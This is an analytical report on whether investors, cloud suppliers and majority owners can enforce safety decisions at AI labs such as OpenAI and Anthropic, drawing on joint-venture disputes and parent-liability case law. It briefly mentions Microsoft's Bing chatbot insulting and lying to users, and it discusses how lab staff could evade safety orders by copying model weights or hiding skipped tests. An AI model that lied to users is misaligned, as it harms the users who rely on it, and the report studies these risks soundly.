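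OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint the board, because that right comes from the Class N shares. Investors might press to weaken those shares, but the Foundation would have to consent, and it would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice first.

The listing would make it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If OpenAI issued 25 percent more shares and sold them all to outsiders, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to 20.8 percent. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take the votes of about 84 percent of the other shares, down from 90 percent. The other shareholders still couldn't remove Kolter or Christiano from the SSC, because neither is a director of the Group.

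The committee's approval right is less secure than the Class N shares because it comes from a contract between the Foundation and the Group. Nine people sit on both boards, so they could weaken the contract without persuading anyone else on the Group's board. They would have to tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't say he can veto it. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of campaigners asked Bonta in May 2026 to check, before any listing, whether the Foundation's structure makes it independent enough. He would have more influence over OpenAI before a listing than after it, when thousands of new shareholders would have bought shares on the existing terms.

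## Whether suppliers of money and computing power outweigh voters: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI had released the model. The two companies had a joint safety board to review new models before release, but Microsoft ran the test without its approval. Microsoft had never put a director on OpenAI's board, and it didn't need one to run the test because it already had the model and its own search engine.

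This is probably the clearest public case of an investor getting around a lab's safety process. Amazon and Google have put far more money into Anthropic than Microsoft had put into OpenAI at the time, but there seems to be no public evidence that either has changed Anthropic's safety conduct.

### Power without votes

An investor can attach conditions to its money. Suppose it promises a lab $10 billion once the lab's annual revenue reaches $50 billion. If the lab is at $48 billion and delays its next model by three months, it loses some sales and may also have to wait longer for the investment. The lab therefore has a reason not to delay, even if the investor never asks for an early release. The investor could just as easily make the money depend on outside safety tests, but the known conditions on Anthropic's funding concern revenue, computing capacity and chip deliveries.

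Suppliers of computing power have a different kind of influence, because they could slow a lab down by delivering late or serving their own models first. This threat is weaker if the lab can quickly rent computers elsewhere or if the supplier would lose a lot of money. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Cutting OpenAI off for a month could therefore cost Microsoft up to $3.3 billion in revenue, so Microsoft would need a very good reason to do it.

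A licence to deploy the lab's models can matter more than either, because the investor can put the model in its own product, with its own filters and on its own timetable, without having to persuade or threaten anyone. Even if the lab's directors delay the lab's own product, they can't delay the investor's unless the contract lets them.

### Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft's 49 percent share in OpenAI, which news reports often described as ownership, was a capped share of the profits of a company that OpenAI's nonprofit ran. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the contracts after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft's votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's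 board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right.

In December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's nonprofit board, who would hear what the directors heard but have no vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI it was confident in the new board's direction. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*, points out that competition regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States were looking closely at such partnerships, which may have been a better reason to leave. Microsoft probably lost little, since senior people at the two companies were in regular contact anyway.

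Microsoft's licence mattered much more than the seat. It covered OpenAI's models but excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. On paper, this gave the nonprofit a strong safety power, because it could withhold OpenAI's most capable system from its largest investor. But the power did not cover a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

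The two companies rewrote these terms twice after the CMA's decision. The table's first column is based on the CMA, the second on OpenAI (2025) and the third on Microsoft (2026).

| | From January 2023 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the stock | Still a major shareholder |
| Licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products last through 2032, even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
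| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, but an independent panel must verify it | Payments no longer depend on it |
| Where OpenAI gets computing power | Only Microsoft until January 2025, when Microsoft moved to a right of first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft has no right of first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy $250 billion more from it | Microsoft is the main supplier, but OpenAI can serve its products on any cloud |
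| Sharing of revenue | Each pays the other | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI and would own 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Over the years, Microsoft has gained ordinary stock while giving up most of its control over OpenAI's computing. When Amazon made a deal with OpenAI and planned to invest $50 billion in the company, Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

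Ending the AGI clause for payments is a modest improvement for safety, because financial interests shouldn't influence a judgement about how powerful an AI system is. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have saved money by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to want the panel to reject that claim.

The licence is more worrying because it might let Microsoft deploy a model whose release the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had halted. The October agreement extended the licence to models beyond AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the public summary doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. The agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 or verified AGI. The contracts restrict how each company may use OpenAI's technology, but the CMA blacked out most of those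 restrictions in its published decision. If the committee could stop ChatGPT from using a model but couldn't stop Microsoft, it would have much less power than it appears to have.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

The companies had tried to deal with this problem through their Deployment Safety Board, which Mira Murati mentioned in her 2026 testimony about Altman. According to Microsoft's statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Teams then documented the model's risks and what they had done about them, sometimes with results from outside testers. The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft also separately reviewed each finished product, where it could add safeguards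 such as content filters.

This design is sensible because the board reviews the model before the product team takes over, and the lab and the investor see the same evidence. But the statement's description of the board includes no penalty for a company that goes ahead without approval.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The Newyorker, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance. Madhyamam Online's summary of their report, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that users didn't know which model they were talking to. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.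 The two accounts may share some sources, since former OpenAI directors had good reason to talk to the reporters behind both.

Microsoft's account of its chatbot tests in India changed. In February 2023, when reporters asked about early sightings of the chatbot, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That did not rule out a later test of GPT-4. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw then told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft later confirmed they had. The confirmation is strong evidence because Microsoft had the most reason to deny the story.

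It's less clear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but that its leadership didn't learn of it at the time. Perhaps more junior staff gave the advice, or the leaders assumed Microsoft had followed it. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Altman hadn't mentioned it.

The companies had created the joint board to decide on such a test before any users tried the model. Microsoft apparently faced no consequences for ignoring the board, and Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said people had "kind of completely ignored" the incident. There is no public evidence that the test hurt anyone, and trying a model on a limited group can be a good way to find problems. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over the test, but Microsoft had real authority because it could run the model without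 anyone else's help.

Microsoft also overrode OpenAI's caution in a more public way. OpenAI warned it against launching the new Bing chatbot too early on a version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by techyes, but Microsoft launched it in February 2023 anyway. Within days the chatbot was insulting users and lying to them, and Microsoft quickly limited its replies. Microsoft said in its 2023 statement that its staff had tested the product extensively before the launch, some of them together with OpenAI. They may simply have missed how the chatbot would behave in long conversations, but Microsoft still launched it when OpenAI wanted to wait.

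The joint board, which Microsoft helped to run, apparently withheld approval from two features that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted in GPT-4. In the winter of 2022 he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to the model, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. It isn't clear whether Microsoft's people or OpenAI's were the cautious ones. Murati's testimony suggests that Altman also tried to avoid the joint board's review of a later model. If so, both companies had trouble respecting a safety process when it interfered with their plans.

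### What the regulators found

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 partly because Microsoft might have helped to bring Altman back to OpenAI by offering jobs to him and the company's staff. British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company with "material influence" can affect another's policy, one with "de facto control" can determine it, and one with a controlling interest has legal control as well. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but didn't control it.

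Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this and said that it alone decided which models to develop and how much to spend on safety. It later told the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. Those examples might be the best evidence on whether an investor can make a lab do what it wants, but the published decision leaves out the details.

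The decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence in safety than it might seem. The CMA relied heavily on changes as recent as January 2025, when OpenAI gained more freedom to get computing power elsewhere, so it might have decided differently a year earlier. It also looked at control over commercial policy, meaning how OpenAI behaves in the market. A company without that control can still release a lab's model to users before the lab thinks it is ready. The India test took place more than two years before the CMA's decision.

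The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report lists the investors' rights to equity, a share of revenue, consultation and some control, along with exclusivity terms. It also describes the labs' commitments to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the cloud companies could gain sensitive technical and business information. Because the staff were studying competition, the report shows what the investors could do but does not establish whether any of them used these rights to change a safety test or a release.

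### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes her and gives most of the figures in the table. The conditions on further money come from the contracts that Anthropic filed in October, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes.

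| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic, without general votes | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the offer price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Money put in | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Least that Anthropic must spend with it | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| What further money depends on | Computing capacity | Revenue targets |
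| Its own competing models | Nova | Gemini |

Amazon also holds notes that would bring its stake to 23.6 percent if they all converted into shares. The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit that Amazon chose not to waive when Anthropic went public. A bigger stake of the same kind would give Amazon more of the profits but still no general vote. But if Amazon or Google sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become ordinary voting stock, according to Anthropic's registration document.

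Anthropic's spending commitments put some pressure on it to keep selling. It owes the money "regardless of actual usage", so delaying a model doesn't reduce the bill. If the payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe Amazon and Google about $3.2 billion every six weeks. It still delayed a training run by at least six weeks in November 2026, though it could use the computers for customers and research in the meantime. A year's delay would be much harder to afford.

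Google's revenue targets create similar pressure. Nolan (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion at once and the rest dependent on milestones. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether acting cautiously for a quarter would make it miss one. But Google's leverage has shrunk. It bought about $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public, which counted towards its commitment and left only $10 billion to come. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from all its share sales, Zinner reports, so it could lose Google's last $10 billion without much trouble. However, it also has about $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year from the end of September.

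Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to reach customers. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its operations that help them compete. A cloud company could put strong pressure on Anthropic to be more careful by refusing to sell a Claude model it thought was unsafe, but there seems to be no public record of any of them doing so.

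Zinner likewise says that Anthropic's suppliers in general have rights under their contracts that their shares don't give them, but that this doesn't prove they have used those rights to apply pressure. An investor could apply pressure in a private phone call, so the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. But Anthropic is in a better position to refuse than OpenAI was in 2022, when Microsoft was its only supplier of computing power. Anthropic can rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete for its business, and each would lose a huge customer by trying to deprive it of computing power.

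## Whether a majority owner's orders are carried out: joint ventures and foreign subsidiaries

On 18 October 2025 the Chinese arm of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia told its employees to follow orders only from managers in China, according to Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). Nexperia owned several of its Chinese companies outright, but in December 2026 it still hadn't regained control of them.

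The owner of an AI lab could have the same trouble. Even if it has the legal right to require a delay, hears about the danger in time and has no supplier working against it, it still needs people at the lab to carry out its order. There seems to be no public case of a lab's managers openly defying a majority owner's lawful safety order, so the evidence has to come from other industries.

### Arm China and the company seal

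Arm, a British company that SoftBank of Japan controls, designs the processors in most of the world's phones. In April 2018 it set up a joint venture, Arm China, to license those designs to Chinese companies. During the dispute over who controlled the venture, Arm did not have a majority stake. Caixin's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020) puts its stake at 49 percent, while Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On* gives 47.3 percent for Arm and 36 percent for Hopu, a Chinese investment firm. But Arm and Hopu agreed on what to do, and together they held more than 80 percent.

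They wanted to remove Allen Wu, Arm China's chairman and chief executive. After a whistleblower complained, Arm investigated and said it had found undisclosed conflicts of interest. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Wu offered discounts to customers who invested in a company of his. Wu denies any conflict of interest. On 4 June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss him.

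Wu stayed in charge, arguing that the board had broken the rules for calling a meeting. He was also Arm China's legal representative, the person Chinese law recognises as acting for a company, and he held its seal, the stamp that makes its documents official. According to Caixin, the seal would let him block changes to the company's registration, so the board could dismiss him but couldn't easily register a replacement. PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* says Wu tried to dismiss his replacements and reportedly used his own security staff to keep representatives of Arm and Hopu out of the Shanghai office.

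Arm's most obvious threat was to stop supplying new designs, but this would have hurt Arm too. Arm China brought in about 18 percent of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2022 and 24 percent the year after, according to Arm's 2023 prospectus.

The standoff lasted almost 23 months. In April 2022 the board unanimously appointed two new chief executives, and Shenzhen authorities accepted one of them, Liu Renchen, as legal representative, according to SoftBank Group's *Arm China Majority Shareholders Announce the Company’s Corporate Governance Issue*. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that Arm had gone to court to get new registration documents and a new seal. Pan, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, wrote that the dispute ended with "the apparent help of the Chinese government". Liu sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee,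 which presumably made him easier for local officials to accept. Arm China still objected that the paperwork was flawed, according to International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*, and Wu later filed several lawsuits.

Wu's removal did not give Arm control of Arm China. Arm had moved its stake to a SoftBank subsidiary a month earlier, and SoftBank's side can appoint only a minority of the directors. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, Arm still warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China. The dispute is strong evidence that a board's clear decision can fail to take effect for two years, even when most of the shareholders support it. It is weaker evidence about majority owners, because Arm China didn't have one.

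### Danone and the second Wahaha

In 1996 Danone, the French food company, formed a joint venture with Hangzhou Wahaha Group, a Chinese drinks maker, and by 2007 there were 39 such ventures. Danone owned 51 percent of them and let its partner run them. Zong Qinghou chaired their boards. He had also run the government-owned Wahaha Group since its founding, according to FoodBev's *Danone and Wahaha to meet halfway*.

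Bizcommunity reports that Danone then found Zong had set up an entire production and distribution network parallel to the joint ventures. Such a network was attractive because the owners of a company outside the ventures kept all of its profit. If a joint venture earned $100 in profit from the same customers, Danone was entitled to $51 and its partners to $49.

In 2007 Danone demanded in arbitration that Wahaha stop competing with their joint ventures through parallel companies. Danone's 51 percent stake was little help by then, because the joint ventures didn't own the parallel companies and their boards couldn't close them. Danone had to rely on its partner's promise not to compete. Zong had the factories, the distributors and the managers' loyalty, and Wahaha Group had a strong claim to the brand. The partners had planned to transfer the Wahaha trademark to the joint venture, but China's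 trademark office never recorded the transfer, and the venture ended up with a licence to use it.

By September 2009, Danone and Wahaha had fought at least 25 lawsuits and arbitrations in five countries, and Danone had lost several of the trademark cases, according to Shine's *Danone, Wahaha split*. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Danone and Wahaha Group to End Joint Venture* (2009) reports that Danone then agreed to sell its 51 percent stake to its Chinese partners, with the support of both governments. A Stockholm arbitration tribunal found that Wahaha had broken its agreements on competition and confidentiality, but the companies had already settled, so the decision had no practical effect. China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone* puts the sale price at $450 million, though neither company disclosed a figure when they announced the deal.

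Danone had to leave even though it was right about the contract. Some China lawyers think this was mostly its own fault. Harris Sliwoski's *Danone v. Wahaha and the China Joint Venture Lessons To Be Learned* summarises an article by Steve Dickinson, formerly a lawyer at the firm, who argued that Danone had broken so many basic rules for doing business in China that trouble was almost inevitable. A more careful majority owner might have put its own manager in charge and made sure of the trademark before investing. Still, without those precautions, Danone's 51 percent gave it much less control.

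### Nexperia loses its Chinese factories

The Nexperia dispute is more complicated because orders were not carried out at two levels. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owned all of Nexperia through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding, and Nexperia owned the companies that ran its Chinese factories.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister froze Nexperia's assets, operations, personnel and intellectual property for one year, citing national security. Three of Nexperia's executives also petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

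Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Yuching Holding still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The court let it keep control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. Wingtech therefore went from complete control to almost none without selling any shares. The court had found signs that Zhang had mishandled a conflict of interest and restricted the powers of European managers. It says that the minister's order played no part in its decision.

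On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products. Two weeks later, headquarters stopped paying the Chinese staff and cut off their access to its systems, according to a timeline in Caixin (2025). The Chinese managers took over the local operations and told employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. When headquarters dismissed John Chang, the head of global sales, the Chinese unit announced that his dismissal had no legal effect in China (Evertiq, *Nexperia China questions dismissal of sales executive*, 2025).

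The Chinese managers were able to refuse because they controlled the factory in Dongguan that assembled and tested the chips. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from there before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia (2026) also accuses the managers of taking company seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and refusing to pay other parts of the group. Headquarters had some leverage too, because Dongguan needed wafers, the silicon discs that carry the unfinished chips. Each side used its leverage, and the other then found alternatives. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafer suppliers within weeks, and headquarters started adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

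The Dutch minister paused the order in November 2025, but the court kept its measures in place, according to Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026). In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, some of them wholly owned, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. Wingtech owns all of Nexperia's shares, and Nexperia could hardly sue it if Wingtech still held the voting rights.

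On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in China. By Wingtech's account, most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

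Nexperia has stopped including five Chinese subsidiaries in its accounts because it lost actual control of them, and it recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told Reuters that the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations, TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports.

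The officials whom the Dutch court appointed say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, so the Chinese managers who defied headquarters may be obeying the ultimate owner rather than rebelling. Wingtech kept that control without its votes, even though headquarters holds the subsidiaries' shares and used to control them.

### Why the orders failed

In each dispute, an official record or court order in China helped the side that refused the owner's orders. Wu was the registered legal representative, and Wahaha Group was the registered owner of the trademark. Nexperia owned its Chinese subsidiaries on paper, but a local court froze those stakes. When an owner has to ask a foreign registry or court to recognise a decision, the other side gains time, even if the owner eventually wins.

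The people who refused also ran the daily business and could keep it going. Employees had to decide whom to obey, and their managers were in the building while the owner was abroad. When Nexperia's headquarters stopped paying its Chinese staff, it may have made it easier for them to obey their local managers. Cutting off pay and computer access is a natural way to punish disobedience, but it leaves employees with little more to fear from headquarters.

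Owners also held back, or suffered serious harm, because they depended on the business they were trying to control. Arm needed its revenue from China, and Nexperia needed its plant in Dongguan.

The disputes' outcomes seem to have depended mostly on the attitude of local authorities. Arm China's board got its way once officials in Shenzhen registered a new representative. Nexperia's headquarters has had no such help in China and is still waiting after more than thirteen months. The French and Chinese governments supported Danone's settlement, but Danone had to give up its stake to get it.

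These three disputes are well known because control failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Most foreign subsidiaries presumably follow instructions without attracting press coverage. All three disputes took place in China, where seals and legal representatives are unusually important, and two involved chipmakers during a trade conflict with the United States. A French parent would probably find it much easier to control a Belgian subsidiary.

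None of the disputes tested a safety order either. They were about money, jobs and which country would control a valuable business. Managers might resist less if an owner only asked them to wait three months, because they would keep their positions and the business would stay in one piece. (The disasters at Bhopal in India and Samarco in Brazil did involve safety, but the arguments about them mostly concern what the owners should have supervised.)

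### What a lab's managers could hold on to

| What helped the people who refused | Nearest equivalent at an AI lab | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The company seal and registration | Administrator passwords and security keys | An American or British board can usually prove its decisions without a seal |
| The Dongguan factory | Model weights and the computers that run them | Staff can copy weights, but running a large model takes a great deal of computing power |
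| Wafers and other supplies | Cloud accounts | A cloud provider can suspend an account from outside the lab |
| Employees who followed local managers | Researchers and engineers | They can easily find work at rival labs |
| A sympathetic court or ministry | Usually none | Most leading labs and their owners are in the same country |

Model weights are the most worrying item because they are easy to copy. Arm warns investors that Arm China keeps some of Arm's intellectual property and customer data on its own systems, and that Arm can't independently ensure their security beyond its audit rights and other customary protections. Similarly, if a lab runs its own systems, its owner couldn't be certain that a dismissed manager had left without a copy of the weights.

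An owner who wants nobody to use a dangerous model has to secure every copy, because the order fails if even one engineer publishes the weights. A stolen copy is also a serious problem for an owner who mainly wants to make money, but the lab can still sell its model. Wu had to hold on to Arm China for almost two years to get what he wanted, while someone determined to release a model might need only a few minutes.

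In other ways a lab's owner is better placed than Arm was. A manager who took over the lab's cloud accounts would still need Amazon, Google or Microsoft to keep the computers running. The owner could show the provider a board resolution and ask it to lock the accounts, which might take hours instead of months. The provider might hesitate if two people claimed to speak for the lab, but Delaware's Court of Chancery can decide fairly quickly who validly holds a company office. Managers of an American lab would also struggle to find a friendly foreign court to freeze the owner's shares.

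The owner might have less success if a government sided with the managers. If the owner ordered a lab to stop supplying a model for military use and the defence ministry told the managers to carry on, the managers would have official support similar to what Nexperia's Chinese unit had. A lab in a different country from its parent, such as Google DeepMind in London, could also face a national security order like the Dutch one, though there is no sign that Britain is considering this.

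Staff loyalty is harder to compare. In China, employees helped their managers by staying and keeping the factories running, while OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Losing staff would matter less if the owner ordered a lab to withhold a finished model, which only a few people need to carry out, than if it ordered months of difficult tests.

Such an order can also fail without anyone openly refusing it. Danone could see Wahaha's drinks in the shops, but an owner who orders more testing might receive a report on time and never learn that the team had skipped the hardest tests, or that managers had let selected customers use the model early and called it a preview. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) describes headquarters asking for information about its own subsidiaries and getting no useful answer,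 but Nexperia knew that something was missing. A lab's owner could guard against hidden noncompliance by sending in its own testers and requiring two people, one of them outside the lab's management, to approve any release of the weights. It would need to set this up while the managers were still willing to cooperate.

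## Whether the law makes parent companies supervise safety or keep their distance

An owner that sends its own testers into an AI lab, or gives one of its people a say over releases, may become legally responsible for harm the lab causes. If it does neither, the victims may be able to claim only against the lab. Parent companies in mining, chemicals and oil have faced this choice for decades.

### How liability can discourage supervision

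A shareholder can normally lose no more than it paid for its shares. This protection, called limited liability, covers parent companies as well as ordinary investors. If a subsidiary causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims or taxpayers bear the rest. A court can disregard the separation between parent and subsidiary ("piercing the corporate veil"), but usually only if the parent used the subsidiary for fraud or similar abuse.

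Suppose a parent owns a lab worth $2 billion. The lab has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs other people $10 billion, and the parent could halve that chance by supervising the lab's safety work. The parent's expected loss depends on when the law makes it pay for damage that the lab can't cover.

| When the parent has to pay | Expected loss if it stays away | Expected loss if it supervises |
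|---|---|---|
| Never | $20 million | $10 million |
| Only if it supervised | $20 million | $50 million |
| Always | $100 million | $50 million |

If only supervising parents have to pay for an accident, the parent saves $30 million by not supervising, even though an accident is then twice as likely. A parent that always has to pay gains $50 million by supervising. Even a parent that never has to pay gains $10 million by supervising, because it could still lose the lab in an accident.

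### The American test

The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). From 1965 to 1972 the food company CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned all of Ott Chemical, which polluted the land around its plant in Michigan. The plant's next owner went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials found thousands of leaking or exploding drums of waste. The federal government wanted CPC to help pay for a clean-up that would cost tens of millions of dollars.

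A trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen Ott's directors and filled Ott's senior posts with its own officials. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) explains that the decision left two ways to hold a parent liable. A court can pierce the corporate veil, or it can find that the parent itself operated the polluting plant. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, a parent doesn't operate a plant just by monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies. Courts also presume that a person who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing its business.

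The justices were still concerned about one CPC employee, G.R.D. Williams, the company's director of governmental and environmental affairs. He had no position at Ott but told Ott how to answer regulators. The court thought he might have gone beyond normal oversight and sent the case back for a closer look. CPC's greatest legal risk therefore came from the person it sent to deal with the plant's environmental problems, although his instructions may not have made the plant any cleaner.

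*Bestfoods* interprets a law on toxic waste, so it wouldn't directly govern an AI accident. But if a court reasoned the same way, Alphabet could read DeepMind's test results and approve its security budget without much legal risk. An Alphabet employee who personally decided which tests a model had to pass would be more like Williams.

### The English tests

English courts put more weight on whether a parent took on responsibility for safety. David Chandler worked for Cape Building Products for 18 months between 1959 and 1962, and in 2007 he learned that asbestos dust there had given him asbestosis, a lung disease. By then the company no longer existed and its remaining insurance excluded the disease, according to the Law Gazette. He sued the parent, Cape plc, which had wholly owned the company.

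Chandler won because the Court of Appeal found, in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), that Cape itself owed Chandler a duty and broke it by failing to advise on precautions. The judges insisted that they weren't piercing the corporate veil. Clifford Chance's *Chandler v Cape* (2012) lists the circumstances that can make a parent responsible: the two businesses have features in common, the parent knows more about health and safety, it knows or should know that the subsidiary's practices are unsafe, and it should foresee that the subsidiary will rely on its knowledge.

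A parent company that knows much more than its subsidiary can't protect itself under this test just by keeping quiet. This could matter for AI, because Google probably knows more about the dangers of large models than almost any small lab it might buy.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court made the test more flexible. The claimants were 1,826 Zambians who said that waste from the Nchanga copper mine had polluted their rivers since 2005, according to Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care for Environmental and Human* (2019). The court held that owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control it but doesn't by itself create a duty to the people the subsidiary harms. The duty depends on how far the parent used that opportunity to take over, supervise or advise on the dangerous work. Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* points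 out a parent might also be liable for issuing a faulty safety policy to the whole group, or for saying that it supervises its subsidiaries when it doesn't.

The court applied the same approach in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021). About 42,500 people in the Niger Delta said leaks from pipelines run by Shell's Nigerian subsidiary had damaged their land and health, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021). 39 Essex Chambers' *Liability of parent companies* explains that lower courts had stopped the claim against the parent after what amounted to a "mini-trial" on the documents. The Supreme Court let the claim continue because Shell arguably owed a duty.

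Neither *Vedanta* nor *Okpabi* held a parent liable, since both decided only whether a claim could go ahead. Still, the English and American approaches would probably treat some actions an AI lab's parent might take quite differently.

| What the parent does | If a court follows *Bestfoods* | If a court follows the English cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the lab's directors and reads its test results | Not liable for this alone | Not liable for this alone |
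| Writes a safety policy for the whole group | Not liable for this alone | Possibly liable if the policy has a serious error |
| Says it checks the lab's models, but doesn't | Probably not liable as an operator | Possibly liable |
| Sends its own staff to run tests or approve releases | Possibly liable | Possibly liable if they are careless |

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. About 40 tonnes of the highly toxic gas escaped and killed several thousand people within days. Some estimates of the eventual death toll exceed 15,000. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, whose American parent, Union Carbide, held 50.9 percent of the shares. Indian state institutions and private investors held the rest.

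In 1982, Union Carbide's own inspectors visited the plant and reported several serious hazards, including the possibility of a toxic release. Union Carbide left the repairs to the Indian company, which reported that it was making them. On the night of the leak, the tank's refrigeration was off and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide says that a disgruntled worker deliberately put water in the tank, while India's government blamed the plant's design and management.

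India sued Union Carbide in New York on behalf of the victims, arguing that a multinational company is one enterprise and should answer for everything its parts do. In 1986 the judge, John Keenan, sent the case to India without ruling on that argument. An appeals court upheld his decision the following year, noting that Indians had managed the plant, that no Americans worked there at the time of the leak and that Union Carbide's part in running it had ended long before.

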